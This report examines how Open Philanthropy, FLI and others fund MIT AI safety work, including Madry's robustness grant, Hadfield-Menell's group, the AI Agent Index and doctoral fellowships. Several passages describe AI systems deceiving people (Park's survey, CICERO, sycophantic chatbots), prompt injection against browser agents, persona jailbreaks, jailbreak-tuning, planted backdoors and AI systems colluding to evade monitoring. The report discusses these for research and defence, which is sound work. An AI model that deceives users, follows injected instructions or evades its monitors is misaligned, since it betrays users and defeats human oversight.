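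The March 2026 version of the paper names Coefficient Giving as the funder but does not name a particular grant. It adds that the funder had no role in the design, analysis or reporting. None of the MIT grants in the funder's database is specifically for the Repository, so the money probably came from Thompson's general awards or reached the team through another institution. Two of the lead researchers also belonged to Ready Research, a separate organisation, and several worked with the University of Queensland. The Initiative has had other effective-altruist-aligned support, including research fellows from the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative.

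Between March and December 2025, the team received 78 suggestions for documents to add to the database and accepted nine. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that maintaining the database depends on continued institutional support, and they promise to mark the website clearly if it becomes a static archive.

### Two descriptions and a list of other funders

MIT and the funder describe FutureTech very differently. Open Philanthropy filed all four awards under potential risks from advanced AI. MIT CSAIL announced the $13 million as support for research on how progress in computing creates economic growth. The risks mentioned in the announcement are to "our ability to sustain economic growth", such as the physical limits on shrinking transistors, and it does not discuss catastrophes. MIT FutureTech likewise says its purpose is to identify the trends that drive computing and AI and study how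 they support science and prosperity.

The two accounts can both be true. An economist forecasting productivity and someone worried about danger from AI both need to know the rate of algorithmic progress. Thompson had economic questions before Open Philanthropy arrived, and the funder seems to have paid for an existing agenda that happened to be useful to it. The difference still affects what the money buys. Some of FutureTech's publications, such as those on quantum computing, patents and Wikipedia's influence on judges, have little to do with AI risk. Its other work includes the Repository and a test for AI systems that cheat on their tasks. The public record does not match awards to papers, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $20.3 million went to each.

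A broad agenda also makes it easier to find other donors. Besides Open Philanthropy, MIT FutureTech lists as funders the National Science Foundation, the consulting firm Accenture, IBM, the MIT-Air Force AI Accelerator and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre. None of these is EA-aligned, and companies and defence bodies have their own reasons to want forecasts of computing. FutureTech does not publish how much each funder gives, so Open Philanthropy's share of the budget is unknown.

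## Robustness and alignment research: the Madry and Hadfield-Menell groups

Open Philanthropy has also funded MIT computer scientists working on AI robustness and alignment, though with far less money than it gave FutureTech. Aleksander Madry received one grant of $1,430,000 for research on adversarial robustness. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who leads the Algorithmic Alignment Group, received part of a large pooled award, and his group later got help through an outside charity.

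### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning system gets it wrong. In a typical case, an image classifier correctly labels a photo of a cat, then labels it a dog after tiny changes to the pixels.

A made-up classifier shows why this can happen. It multiplies each of an image's 10,000 pixels by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and one cat photo scores 2. An attacker changes each pixel by 0.03 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), darkening the pixels with positive weights and brightening the others. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0003, but all 10,000 together lower it by 3, to −1, so the classifier answers "dog". Deep neural networks are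 much more complicated, but for such small changes to an image they behave enough like a weighted sum for similar attacks to work.

Adversarial training tries to remove this weakness by training the model on attacked images. Madry and four co-authors gave it its standard form in 2017:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

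Here x is an image, y is its correct label, θ stands for the model's parameters and L is its loss on the image. The attacker adds a change δ, which may not alter any pixel by more than ε. The inner maximum is the loss from the most damaging change within that limit. The trainer chooses θ to make the average of that loss as small as possible, which is the outer minimum.

Suppose the trainer can choose between two classifiers. Classifier A is the one above. Classifier B relies on fewer pixels, so the sizes of its weights add up to 20 instead of 100. It gives the clean photo a score of only 1, but the attack can lower that score by at most 0.03 × 20, or 0.6. A common loss for a cat photo with score s is ln(1 + e^(−s)), which gives these values:

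| Classifier | Clean score | Clean loss | Attacked score | Attacked loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.13 | −1 | 1.31 |
| B | 1 | 0.31 | 0.4 | 0.51 |

Ordinary training selects A because it has the lower clean loss, while adversarial training selects B because it has the lower attacked loss. B still outputs "cat" after the attack but is less confident about the clean photo. Real networks trained adversarially also tend to lose some accuracy on ordinary images.

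Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the trainer approximates it by taking several small steps in the direction that raises the loss, pulling the image back whenever it goes past the limit. This makes every training step take several times as much computation. It also protects only against the kind of change the trainer searched for, so a network that withstands faint changes to pixels may still fail when someone rotates the picture. Language models are harder to protect because a user can type anything and nobody has a good definition of a "small" change to a request.

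### The grant to Madry

In February 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,430,000 over three years for Madry's research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". It published no fuller reason for this grant, but it explained a related gift of $100,000 to Stanford University for research by Dan Boneh and his doctoral student Florian Tramèr. In that explanation, it described machine-learning security as a way to probe a model's worst-case performance and a promising route to models that do "the right thing" in general.

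The argument seems to be that average performance is the wrong measure for a system that could do great harm. A photo app can mislabel one picture in a thousand with little consequence, but an AI system that controls something dangerous needs a far lower failure rate, especially if someone can search for an input that makes it fail.

Research on image robustness might contribute nothing to AI alignment, because a model could resist every attack on its input images and still pursue a goal that its designers never wanted. A defender of the grant would reply that an advanced system may also misbehave only on rare inputs, and that methods for finding such inputs and training against them should carry over. In 2021 this reply was mostly a guess about systems that did not exist yet.

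Open Philanthropy supported the same field at other universities with smaller grants. Good Ventures lists $730,000 for Ludwig Schmidt at the University of Washington. Open Philanthropy reports that Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon University and Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley, received $330,000 each, and it recommended $265,000 for Cihang Xie at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Each grant also ran for three years. Madry's award was about twice as large as Schmidt's and more than four times as large as Kolter's or Song's, which suggests that the funder saw his group as a centre of the field.

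Madry's $1,430,000 is exactly $1.3 million plus 10 percent, and $330,000 is $300,000 plus 10 percent. The extra 10 percent may be the funder's maximum for overhead. If so, Madry had about $433,000 a year for research, enough for several students and postdocs but far less than the $3.3 million a year from FutureTech's largest grant.

### From MIT to Stanford and OpenAI

Open Philanthropy also recommended grants of $330,792 each for Dimitris Tsipras and Shibani Santurkar, former members of Madry's group who had moved from MIT to Stanford. It described Tsipras's grant, which came to about $110,000 a year, as support for early-career research on adversarial robustness, the subject Madry also worked on. Grants like these kept people trained at MIT in the field, but any research capacity they built was at Stanford.

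Madry joined OpenAI in 2023. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports that when he left in May 2026, he described almost three years there, so he probably joined no earlier than the middle of 2023. On December 6, 2023, he submitted a *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023) to a US Senate forum as OpenAI's Head of Preparedness. Three days later, in the talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (2023), he spoke about a new team he was building. The MIT grant was due to run until about February 2024, so he left for OpenAI during the grant's last year.

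The Preparedness team assesses whether OpenAI's most advanced models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons or by acting on their own. Madry led it for about a year. In July 2024, OpenAI moved him to a job on AI reasoning but said he would still work on core AI safety, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Connecticut.

He left in May 2026, intending to work on how AI could change the economy. On October 19 he announced that he was going back. In posts quoted by La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026), he wrote that his departure had become "more of a sabbatical" and that AI had entered "a different regime" of progress. He will work with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the pace of AI progress and what it implies for the company. He has kept his MIT professorship throughout, and as of October 2026 Infobae describes him as still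 on leave from it.

In 2024 Madry was also on leave as director of MIT's Center for Deployable Machine Learning and as a faculty co-lead of its AI Policy Forum. He could return, but a laboratory needs a professor present to recruit and supervise students and to apply for the next award. Open Philanthropy's list of direct grants to MIT shows no second award for robustness, whereas FutureTech received four awards in a little over four years. It isn't clear whether Open Philanthropy declined to renew the robustness grant or nobody applied for a renewal.

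This looks like a loss of capacity for MIT, but it may not be one for a funder trying to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Madry, whom the funder had backed, went on to lead the assessment of catastrophic risk at OpenAI, one of the most important AI companies, and that work has since become urgent. In September 2026, OpenAI rated its model Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in the framework that Madry's old team applies and one that no earlier OpenAI model had reached.

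But OpenAI would presumably have hired a prominent robustness researcher even without a philanthropic grant, so the funder can't claim much of the credit for the move. A company can also reassign its head of preparedness at short notice, as OpenAI did, and it decides what its staff may publish. A professor who studies the same models from outside has more freedom to criticise them.

### How the 2025 call ranked robustness

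By 2025 the funder had become more interested in the problem that Madry worked on and less impressed by the technique associated with him. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* set aside about $40 million for technical projects, to spend over five months. It listed 21 research areas and marked eight as favourites. Half of those favourites fell under adversarial machine learning:

- jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do things its developers clearly tried to prevent
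- control evaluations, which test whether monitoring and restrictions would hold if AI systems worked together to get around them
- backdoors and other stress tests, in which researchers deliberately plant a hidden fault in a model and see whether standard safety training removes it
- alternatives to adversarial training

The only unstarred topic in that group was robust unlearning, which means erasing dangerous knowledge from a model so thoroughly that nobody can recover it.

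In the last starred item, Open Philanthropy wrote that adversarial training, like the other leading alignment techniques, had failed to produce agents based on language models that reliably avoid misaligned goals. It asked for work on methods such as latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal signals during training instead of its input. If many different prompts lead to the same internal state, a trainer using this method may not have to guess the exact words that would set off bad behaviour.

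Worst-case thinking also appears in one of the call's starred areas, on estimating the probability of misbehaviour too rare to show up in random tests. If a model does something terrible once in ten million requests, a developer who runs 100,000 tests will almost certainly miss it. A product that handles a billion requests a day would do it about 100 times daily.

The funder's 2021 bet has partly succeeded. The funder now considers adversarial testing necessary for any assurance that an AI system has a low chance of catastrophic failure, which is close to its original stated reason for funding security research. The original method, adversarial training, has done less well, at least by the funder's account. Researchers might fairly answer that nobody designed adversarial training on images to give a language model the right goals.

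The terms suited universities fairly well. Grants would normally range from $50,000 to $5 million, and applicants began with a 300-word description. The call covered projects lasting six months to two years, as well as start-up money for new academic laboratories, including those of people still looking for a faculty job. A university that had lost a senior researcher could in principle have used this money to help recruit a junior one.

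Applications closed on April 15, 2025, and Open Philanthropy hoped to decide on each proposal within about two months. In November 2025, its list of direct grants still contained no technical safety award to MIT apart from Madry's. This is only moderate evidence that MIT groups won nothing, because an award might not have been published yet or might have gone through an intermediary.

### Serving a person whose goals are only partly specified

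Robustness research usually assumes that the trainer knows the right answer, such as the label "cat" for an image, while Hadfield-Menell's group starts with cases where nobody has written the right answer down. Open Philanthropy describes the group as studying how people and AI systems interact in value learning, incentives, recommendation, debugging and policy. Value learning means inferring what a person wants from what they say and do. It is necessary because people never state everything they want, and a system that pursues only their stated wishes can make them worse off.

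For example, someone might have a system with 100 hours of working time and care about two tasks but mention only the first. If the system spends a hours on the first task and b on the second, the person's satisfaction is √a + √b, so each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before. The system starts with 20 hours on the first task and 80 on the second, which gives a satisfaction of 13.4. As it shifts time to the first task, satisfaction rises, reaching 14.1 at 50 hours each. But the system counts only the first task, so it keeps shifting time until that task gets all 100 hours and satisfaction has fallen to 10.

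Anyone who checked on the system halfway would have concluded it was working well. A more capable system would have reached the bad outcome sooner. Recommendation systems are a practical example, because a video site can easily count clicks but can't directly measure whether people are glad they watched.

Adding the second task to the instructions solves this example, but in practice more tasks will come up. The alternative is to have the system treat an instruction as evidence of what the person wants, and remain somewhat uncertain about it. Suppose someone asks a booking assistant for the cheapest flight, which involves a night in an airport, and a direct flight costs $60 more. From the person's past trips, the assistant estimates a 70 percent chance that they would pay $150 to avoid that night and a 30 percent chance that they don't mind it at all.

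Booking the cheapest flight then has an expected cost of 0.7 × $150, or $105, on top of the fare. Booking the direct flight costs $60 extra. If the assistant asks first, and the interruption takes $2 worth of the person's time, the expected cost is 0.7 × $60 + $2, or $44, so asking is the best choice. At a probability of 99 percent, asking would cost $61.40, so the assistant should book the direct flight without asking.

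In this approach, a system defers to people because it is uncertain about what they want, so it stops deferring once it becomes certain. That is fine when the certainty is justified, but a system with a poor model of human wishes could become confident and wrong, and it would then have no reason to ask for correction. It is also hard to infer what people want from their behaviour, since they often act against their own interests or want different things on different days. Many systems serve several people at once, which is partly why a group working on alignment would also study incentives and policy.

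### A share of a pooled grant

Hadfield-Menell's first known support from Open Philanthropy came in April 2022, when the funder paid for a set of alignment projects that used deep learning. It had invited anyone working in universities, in industry or independently to propose projects costing up to $1 million over up to two years. Hadfield-Menell appears among the recipients under "truthful and honest AI".

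A truthful model makes only true statements, while an honest model's statements match what the model treats as true. Researchers disagree about what it would mean for a language model to believe something. Both truthfulness and honesty are hard to achieve because people who rate a model's answers want the truth but reward answers that look true to them. When they can't check an answer, it can look true and still be false.

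Hadfield-Menell's share of the money is not public. In 2022, Open Philanthropy gave a total of $14,459,002 under *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. Good Ventures' entry of the same title, after an update in May 2025, lists 24 recipients and a total of $16,604,737. An equal split among those 24 would be about $690,000 each, but the list is incomplete and the projects were surely different sizes. Given the limit in the invitation, he probably received less than $1 million.

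Pooling makes it easier for a funder to back two dozen researchers at once, see who does good work and offer some of them more funding. David Bau of Northeastern University, for example, was in the same pool and later received $562,128 over two years for research on interpreting language models. The funder's MIT list includes no comparable direct award to Hadfield-Menell.

### What $30,000 buys outside the university

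In September 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended a much smaller grant for the Algorithmic Alignment Group through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). The grant was $30,000 over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. That is $10,000 a year, far less than the cost of a doctoral student. It followed support in March 2024, of an unstated amount.

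BERI's support is valuable because it lets the group act quickly. BERI offers help that would be "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels", such as buying software, equipment and food, paying for car journeys and hiring experts. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty*, BERI can hire a research assistant for a month at two days' notice, pay a contractor in another country, or order from a supplier that the university doesn't support. A student who needs a web developer for three weeks to put a database online could use this kind of help, because university paperwork might take longer than the job.

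The case is stronger because MIT might have had to cover up to $14,200 in overhead if the same $30,000 had been a sponsored award. Someone would also have had to write a proposal and a budget first.

BERI asked 58 users across its 14 university collaborations whether its help mattered, and 28 answered in January 2022. According to BERI, respondents said that, on average, 35 percent of the projects it had helped would not have happened otherwise, and another 54 percent would have been slower or taken more of their time. One respondent said BERI's involvement had made some projects harder.

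These figures are probably too favourable. The respondents received the help for free, more than half of the people BERI asked did not reply, and BERI deliberately chose mostly people it had helped recently. The averages also give someone with one project the same weight as someone with ten. Even so, the answers fit the kind of help BERI offers, which removes small obstacles and seldom decides whether a research programme exists. One respondent complained that after leaving their organisation they no longer qualified for BERI's help and had to move their operations elsewhere, although they would have liked to stay.

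By July 2022 BERI had received over $7 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy and more than $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Having several donors gives it some protection if Good Ventures loses interest, though these donors share much the same concerns about AI. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended another $70,000 so that BERI could take on more university groups the following year, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

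Unlike Madry's grant, none of this support for Hadfield-Menell's group appears under MIT's name in the funder's database, so it is easy to overlook. The sums are small enough that losing them would inconvenience the group but not seriously harm it.

### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has ties to Hadfield-Menell's group and a practical use for regulators. It documents 30 AI agents, which are products that carry out multi-step tasks, such as booking a trip or updating a customer database, with little supervision. Two of the nine authors were at MIT: Pinar Ozisik and Stephen Casper, who worked in Hadfield-Menell's group on an outside fellowship. Hadfield-Menell is not an author, and the other seven came from seven other institutions, so MIT can claim only part of the credit, although it hosts the website.

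The team began with 95 candidates, found with help from language models. To qualify, an agent had to work with little oversight, pursue complex goals, act on its surroundings through software tools and handle vague instructions. It also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and suited to general tasks. It needed some sign of importance as well, such as a developer worth at least $1 billion or 10,000 searches for its name. The cutoff date was December 31, 2025.

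Seven of the authors then filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, from public documents, websites and demonstrations. At least one other person checked each entry. The developers had four weeks to send corrections. Fewer than a quarter responded at all, and only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

The team found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Of these gaps, 135 (59 percent) were among the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, which made up 18 percent of the table, or eight fields per agent. Business automation products had the highest share of these fields empty, at 66 percent, compared with 60 percent for browser agents and 44 percent for chat products. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, was the only agent with information in all eight. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer disclosed no results from internal safety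 tests.

Developers often publish safety tests of the language model inside an agent, but these are a poor substitute for tests of the agent itself, because a model that is harmless in a chat window can be dangerous with access to a bank account. Staufer and colleagues name four agents whose developers had published a safety document for the agent itself, but elsewhere they count only two, including ChatGPT Agent, so the exact number is uncertain.

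The Index also shows how companies handle the booking assistant's problem of when to ask the user. Three programming agents require confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files, and four browser agents require it only before high-risk steps such as payments. Perplexity's browser, Comet, continues without asking once it has started. Twenty agents have a documented way for the user to pause or stop them, but four that act on their own have none.

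The adversarial attacks Madry studied also appear in these products as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and an agent that reads it carries them out. The attacker can write anything, whereas Madry's work on images limited attacks to small changes in pixels. The Index lists documented weaknesses of this kind for two of the five browser agents, including Comet, and only seven of the 30 products had built-in defences.

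An empty field means the team found no public information, so a company may have tested its agent thoroughly without publishing the results. The team did not test any agents itself. The Index is therefore evidence about disclosure, and buyers can't use it to identify the safest product. It will also become outdated quickly, because 24 of the 30 agents were new or had major updates in 2024 and 2025. The first edition, covering 2024, used such different criteria that readers can't easily compare the two, and anyone producing a third will have to fill in most of the table again.

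## Fellowships for MIT doctoral and postdoctoral researchers

FLI funded the fellowship that Stephen Casper, one of the two MIT researchers who co-wrote the AI Agent Index, held in Hadfield-Menell's group through the Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI Existential Safety. *FLI October 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) announced these fellowships for both doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. An older programme, the Open Phil AI Fellowship, supported four other MIT students between 2018 and 2022.

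### Terms of the Buterin fellowships

A doctoral fellow gets tuition and fees for five years, a stipend of $40,000 a year and a $10,000 fund for research costs such as travel and computing, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*. These amounts apply in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. The institute may extend the funding beyond five years.

Excluding tuition, a full five-year fellowship is worth $210,000 if the $10,000 research fund is paid once, or $250,000 if it is paid yearly. The stipend makes up $200,000 of either total. Jones (2022), in *FLI July 2022 Newsletter*, described the $10,000 as part of the "annual funding", which suggests the higher figure, but FLI's current wording could mean either. In 2022, FLI also covered only the stipend set by the student's own programme, up to $40,000, so a fellow whose department paid $37,000 would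 presumably have received $37,000.

Postdoctoral fellows get $80,000 a year and a research fund of the same size, according to *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Under the 2022 terms, the funding lasted three years, but FLI renewed it annually and only if the fellow's progress report was satisfactory.

Postdoctoral applicants must first find a mentor at the host university, usually a professor, who commits in writing to support their research, according to Harvard's *Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*. Doctoral applicants can apply before a university has admitted them, and FLI reimburses short-listed candidates for their application fees at up to five PhD programmes. FLI chooses whom to fund in both cases, but it can't place anyone in a laboratory without the laboratory's agreement.

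### What counts as existential safety research

FLI defines an existential catastrophe as one that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, for example by causing human extinction. It funds analysis of the most probable ways AI could cause such a catastrophe and of which research would reduce the risk. It also funds technical work that could help reduce the risk to extremely low levels. Examples include giving AI systems objectives that don't reward deceiving their overseers or amassing resources, and protecting advanced AI from cyberattacks.

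Research on preventing smaller disasters does not automatically qualify for the fellowship, nor does research that simply makes AI more competent. FLI gives the examples of stopping self-driving cars from crashing and stopping software that predicts reoffending from discriminating by race, work it calls valuable but outside the fellowship's scope.

Both kinds of work can qualify if they belong to a coherent plan for reducing existential risk, so much depends on how the applicant explains the project. If two students proposed the same experiment on image classifiers, FLI might fund only the one who showed how the result would carry over to a dangerous system. Madry's robustness grant was hard to judge because of the same uncertainty about whether results would carry over, but here the applicant has to make that case in advance.

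### Two fellows at MIT

Few of FLI's fellows have been at MIT. FLI lists 17 technical doctoral fellows in the classes of 2022 to 2026. Casper is the only one at MIT, while six were at the University of California, Berkeley. One of the four postdoctoral fellows, Peter Park (class of 2023), was at MIT. FLI also runs a doctoral fellowship on AI governance between the United States and China. Its page, *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships*, lists five people, none of them at MIT.

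The class of 2022 was by far the largest, with nine fellows, eight of them doctoral students. An external panel of 25 academics chose them from almost 100 applicants. No later class has had more than four technical fellows, and no postdocs are listed after 2024.

In October 2025 alone, Amazon funded nine MIT doctoral students to work on core areas of AI such as computer vision, according to MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Nine MIT PhD students named Amazon AI Fellows* (2025). FLI and the Open Phil AI Fellowship supported fewer MIT students than that in all their doctoral classes combined.

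### Casper's research

Casper's best-known early work as a fellow concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of turning a language model into a helpful assistant. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the assistant to score well with that second model. In 2023 Casper and colleagues published a critique of the method, *Open problems and fundamental limitations of reinforcement learning from human feedback*.

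The title separates problems that better engineering might solve from ones inherent in the method. Disagreement among raters is an example of the second type. Suppose 60 percent of raters want blunt medical advice and 40 percent want it softened. A single score that predicts the average rater's preference will favour bluntness, so the assistant will learn to be blunt with everyone. Collecting ten times as many ratings would only make the score a more precise estimate of the majority's preference.

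FLI also lists two 2023 papers on red teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its faults. In one, Casper and others bypassed models' safety training by having the models adopt a persona.

His doctoral thesis dealt with model tampering. In an ordinary test, a researcher types a harmful request and sees whether the model refuses. In a tampering test, the researcher also changes the model's weights (its learned parameters) or internal signals to check whether a model that refuses still has the harmful ability. A developer can use the same attacks in training to make a model harder to corrupt, much as Madry's method trained classifiers on attacked images.

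This matters most for open-weight models. A company can monitor a closed model for abuse and block users, but it can't do this with a copy that someone has downloaded. That person can train the model further on harmful examples until it stops refusing harmful requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), which Casper wrote with Hadfield-Menell and others, surveys technical safeguards that could help at each stage of a model's life, from the selection of training data to monitoring after release. For instance, if a developer filters out dangerous material before training, a thief or malicious user has less knowledge to recover.

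Casper also contributed to TamperBench, a common set of tests for these safeguards. Before such a benchmark, developers could each choose which attacks to test their defences against, so their claims were hard to compare. FAR.AI, a research organisation, summarises the February 2026 paper on its page *Stephen Casper*. The team ran nine types of attack on 21 open-weight models, trying many settings for each, and measured whether the models remained useful as well as safe. The most damaging attack was generally jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts.

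Some of Casper's other work has little to do with human extinction and doesn't obviously meet FLI's definition. The Algorithmic Alignment Group lists 2025 papers on the abuse of video deepfakes and on unreliable tests of whether language models reflect different cultures. The definition seems to have mattered more for choosing him than for controlling his later research, which is how a fellowship should work if the aim is to back a person.

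He finished his doctorate in 2026 and is now an assistant professor of public policy at Harvard, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Stephen Casper*. FLI's money helped produce a professor who plans to split his time about evenly between technical safeguards and governance. His laboratory will be at Harvard, so MIT gains no new position, though it keeps a collaborator nearby.

### Park's survey of AI deception

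Park held his fellowship in Max Tegmark's laboratory, according to The Conversation's *Peter S. Park*, so FLI was paying for a researcher in its president's group. FLI had an external panel choose the first class, and a similar panel in 2023 would have limited Tegmark's influence. But FLI's fellowship page contains no rule for applicants who want to work with one of its officers. Since FLI asks fellows to avoid conflicts of interest, it would do well to publish one.

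The main product was a survey of deception by AI systems. Park, Goldstein and colleagues define deception as regularly giving people false beliefs while pursuing some goal other than accuracy. The definition doesn't require intent, so a critic can't dismiss an example by arguing that a machine doesn't mean to lie. It also excludes ordinary mistakes, such as a chatbot repeating a wrong date from its training data. But a chatbot that tells users whatever they already believe, because they then rate it more highly, is deceptive by this definition.

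The survey covers specialised systems and general-purpose language models. Its leading specialised example is CICERO, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. CICERO is fairly weak evidence about chatbots, since deceiving other players is a normal way to win at Diplomacy, but it shows that a system can learn to deceive when deception helps it succeed. The general-purpose examples matter more because developers meant those systems to be helpful. The risks Park and colleagues describe include fraud, election tampering and people losing control of AI, and only the last clearly falls under FLI's definition.

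The journal *Patterns* published the survey on May 10, 2024. As Live Science reported in *'Master of deception'*, the survey drew on dozens of earlier empirical studies. Its contribution was therefore to collect and interpret evidence, and it inherits the weaknesses of those studies. FLI's postdoctoral page still has "No results to show yet" in place of results, so it is a poor guide to what FLI's postdocs have achieved.

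### Work during a fellowship and work because of it

Park and O'Gara (2023) had published a summary of the survey in *AI Deception* by December 2 of that year. FLI's first postdoctoral posts began in the autumn, and if Park's did too, he and four co-authors at other institutions had a complete version within about three months. They may well have started work on it before the fellowship began. The money could still have helped with revisions and publicity, but it probably wasn't the reason the survey exists.

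Casper's case is harder to judge. SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025), a contributor profile from an AI conference in Singapore, lists the Buterin fellowship as his support, so FLI was paying him for at least three years. But computer science students at MIT are normally paid from an adviser's grant or for teaching. Without FLI, Casper might have done much the same research with Hadfield-Menell, on money that Hadfield-Menell could now spend on another student. If so, FLI's funding gave the group a little more capacity and Casper more freedom to choose his subjects.

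The fellowship may also have brought researchers together. FLI credits the feedback paper to three members of the class of 2022: Casper at MIT, Cynthia Chen at ETH Zurich and Usman Anwar at Cambridge. They may have met at the events FLI invites fellows to, but they may equally have known each other already, because few students worked on AI safety in 2022.

Comparing the fellows with the applicants FLI narrowly rejected would be more informative than any list of papers. If the rejected applicants published as much on the same subjects, the fellowships mainly changed who funded the research.

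### The employment pledge

Technical fellows must now confirm that they know FLI's view that joining certain AI companies, even to work on safety, is "a net negative for humanity". They must also agree that if they take a job at such a company within two years of completing the fellowship, they will give half their pay to a charity that both they and FLI accept.

The condition covers companies that are racing to build AI at or above human level and are "not pushing for strong binding AI regulation". FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples.

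Suppose a former fellow joins OpenAI one year after finishing, on a salary of $240,000 plus shares worth $160,000 a year. The fellow must donate half of each month's salary and half the shares, a total of $200,000 a year, which is as much as FLI's stipend paid over the entire doctorate. The pledge applies to gross pay, so the fellow pays any tax from the other half, although American donors can usually deduct gifts to charity.

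The wording doesn't say when the donations end. The two-year limit applies to when the job starts. If the fellow stayed at OpenAI for three years, a literal reading would require $600,000 in donations. If FLI meant the duty to end two years after the fellowship, the total would be $200,000. Another fellow who joined 25 months after finishing would owe nothing. The published text also sets no penalty for breaking the promise.

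FLI has not dated the change, but the 2022 terms in the newsletter contain no pledge. The current text names xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, so that version can't be older than that year. It appears on the page for the application round that closed in November 2025, so it probably applied to the class of 2026 and possibly to one or two classes before it. Casper and Park won their fellowships under earlier calls, and probably neither had to sign. The page for US-China governance fellows has no pledge, so they could apparently join a company's policy team and keep all their pay.

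#### Conflicts of interest

FLI's stated aim is a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". AI companies often pay staff partly in equity, so a researcher who reports a serious danger may lose money if people believe the report. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over AI safety in September 2026, two months before his equity would have vested. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He evidently thought people would find him more credible without the shares.

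Even before being hired, a doctoral student who hopes to work at OpenAI has a reason to avoid embarrassing it, and the pledge makes that job less attractive. In an April 2025 article listed on AI Frontiers' *Stephen Casper* page, Casper compares corporate capture of AI research to the tobacco industry's influence on science. A simpler argument for the pledge is that a charity that thinks these companies are dangerous has little reason to train their staff for free.

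But the pledge only halves the conflict, because a former fellow who keeps half the shares still gains when the company does well. Coxon's resignation shows that the prospect of equity doesn't silence everyone.

#### A funder's influence on careers and opinions

The objection to the pledge is that FLI has attached its own contested judgement to money for education. Many people who worry about AI think safety researchers do more good inside the leading companies, where they can test unreleased models and argue against a launch. Madry went from MIT to lead OpenAI's work on catastrophic risk. A fellow who did the same under this pledge would have to give up half the salary, even if the move made a disaster less likely.

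The two main funders of MIT's safety research seem to differ on this. Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy from 2019, wrote in a farewell post that he was leaving to help Anthropic design the character of its model Claude. He spoke only for himself, but he showed the post to both organisations before publishing it. FLI would class this move as harmful.

The test about regulation is more troubling because it depends on a company's politics. Two companies could build equally dangerous systems, and only the one that lobbied for binding rules would be exempt. A fellow must acknowledge FLI's assessment but doesn't have to agree with it, and the financial penalty depends on that assessment either way. Even Buterin has distanced himself from FLI's politics. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety* reports his worry that big political campaigns over AI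 could lead to authoritarian outcomes or a backlash.

The pledge may also affect who applies, because it is a big sacrifice for a talented student who has other offers and is undecided about joining an AI company, but no sacrifice for someone who would never join one. Over time FLI could end up with fellows who already agreed with it, which would make the community more independent of companies but less varied in its opinions.

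Casper's case offers a little evidence about whether FLI's money shapes its recipients' views. His profile on FLI's website, *Stephen Casper*, called him an effective altruist. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, he described himself as "EA adjacent, adjacent, adjacent". He told Shapira that he supports a pause in AI development, as FLI does. He also said he would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals, whereas FLI's definition of fundable research includes work on AI objectives.

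Casper explains the shift in his thinking by pointing to events rather than funders. Grok, xAI's chatbot, praised Hitler in 2025 and later made it easy for users to undress people in photos. Casper argued that by the end of 2023 researchers already understood how to prevent such failures, but the companies hadn't applied that knowledge. He concluded that better governance would now help more than better alignment methods. He began to think this way in 2022 and 2023, just as the fellowship started, so FLI may have influenced him, but his views on alignment research moved further from his funder's. On his Harvard page, he writes that he "never has and never will work for big tech", so the pledge would not have required him to give anything up.

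### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

Open Philanthropy ran a larger and less restrictive programme for doctoral students from 2018 to 2022. It offered the same $40,000 stipend, tuition and fees, and $10,000 for research in each year of the award. According to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020), the fellowship was open to any AI research topic. Open Philanthropy looked for people who cared about the long-term effects of AI, then gave them a "broad mandate" to decide what work would be most valuable.

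FLI's doctoral fellowship is for new students who plan to work on existential safety, or for existing students who would otherwise lack the money to do so. Open Philanthropy's fellowship also welcomed students who already had funding, according to Bergal's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021). It mainly offered those students, who could have done a doctorate without it, a community that gathered once or twice a year.

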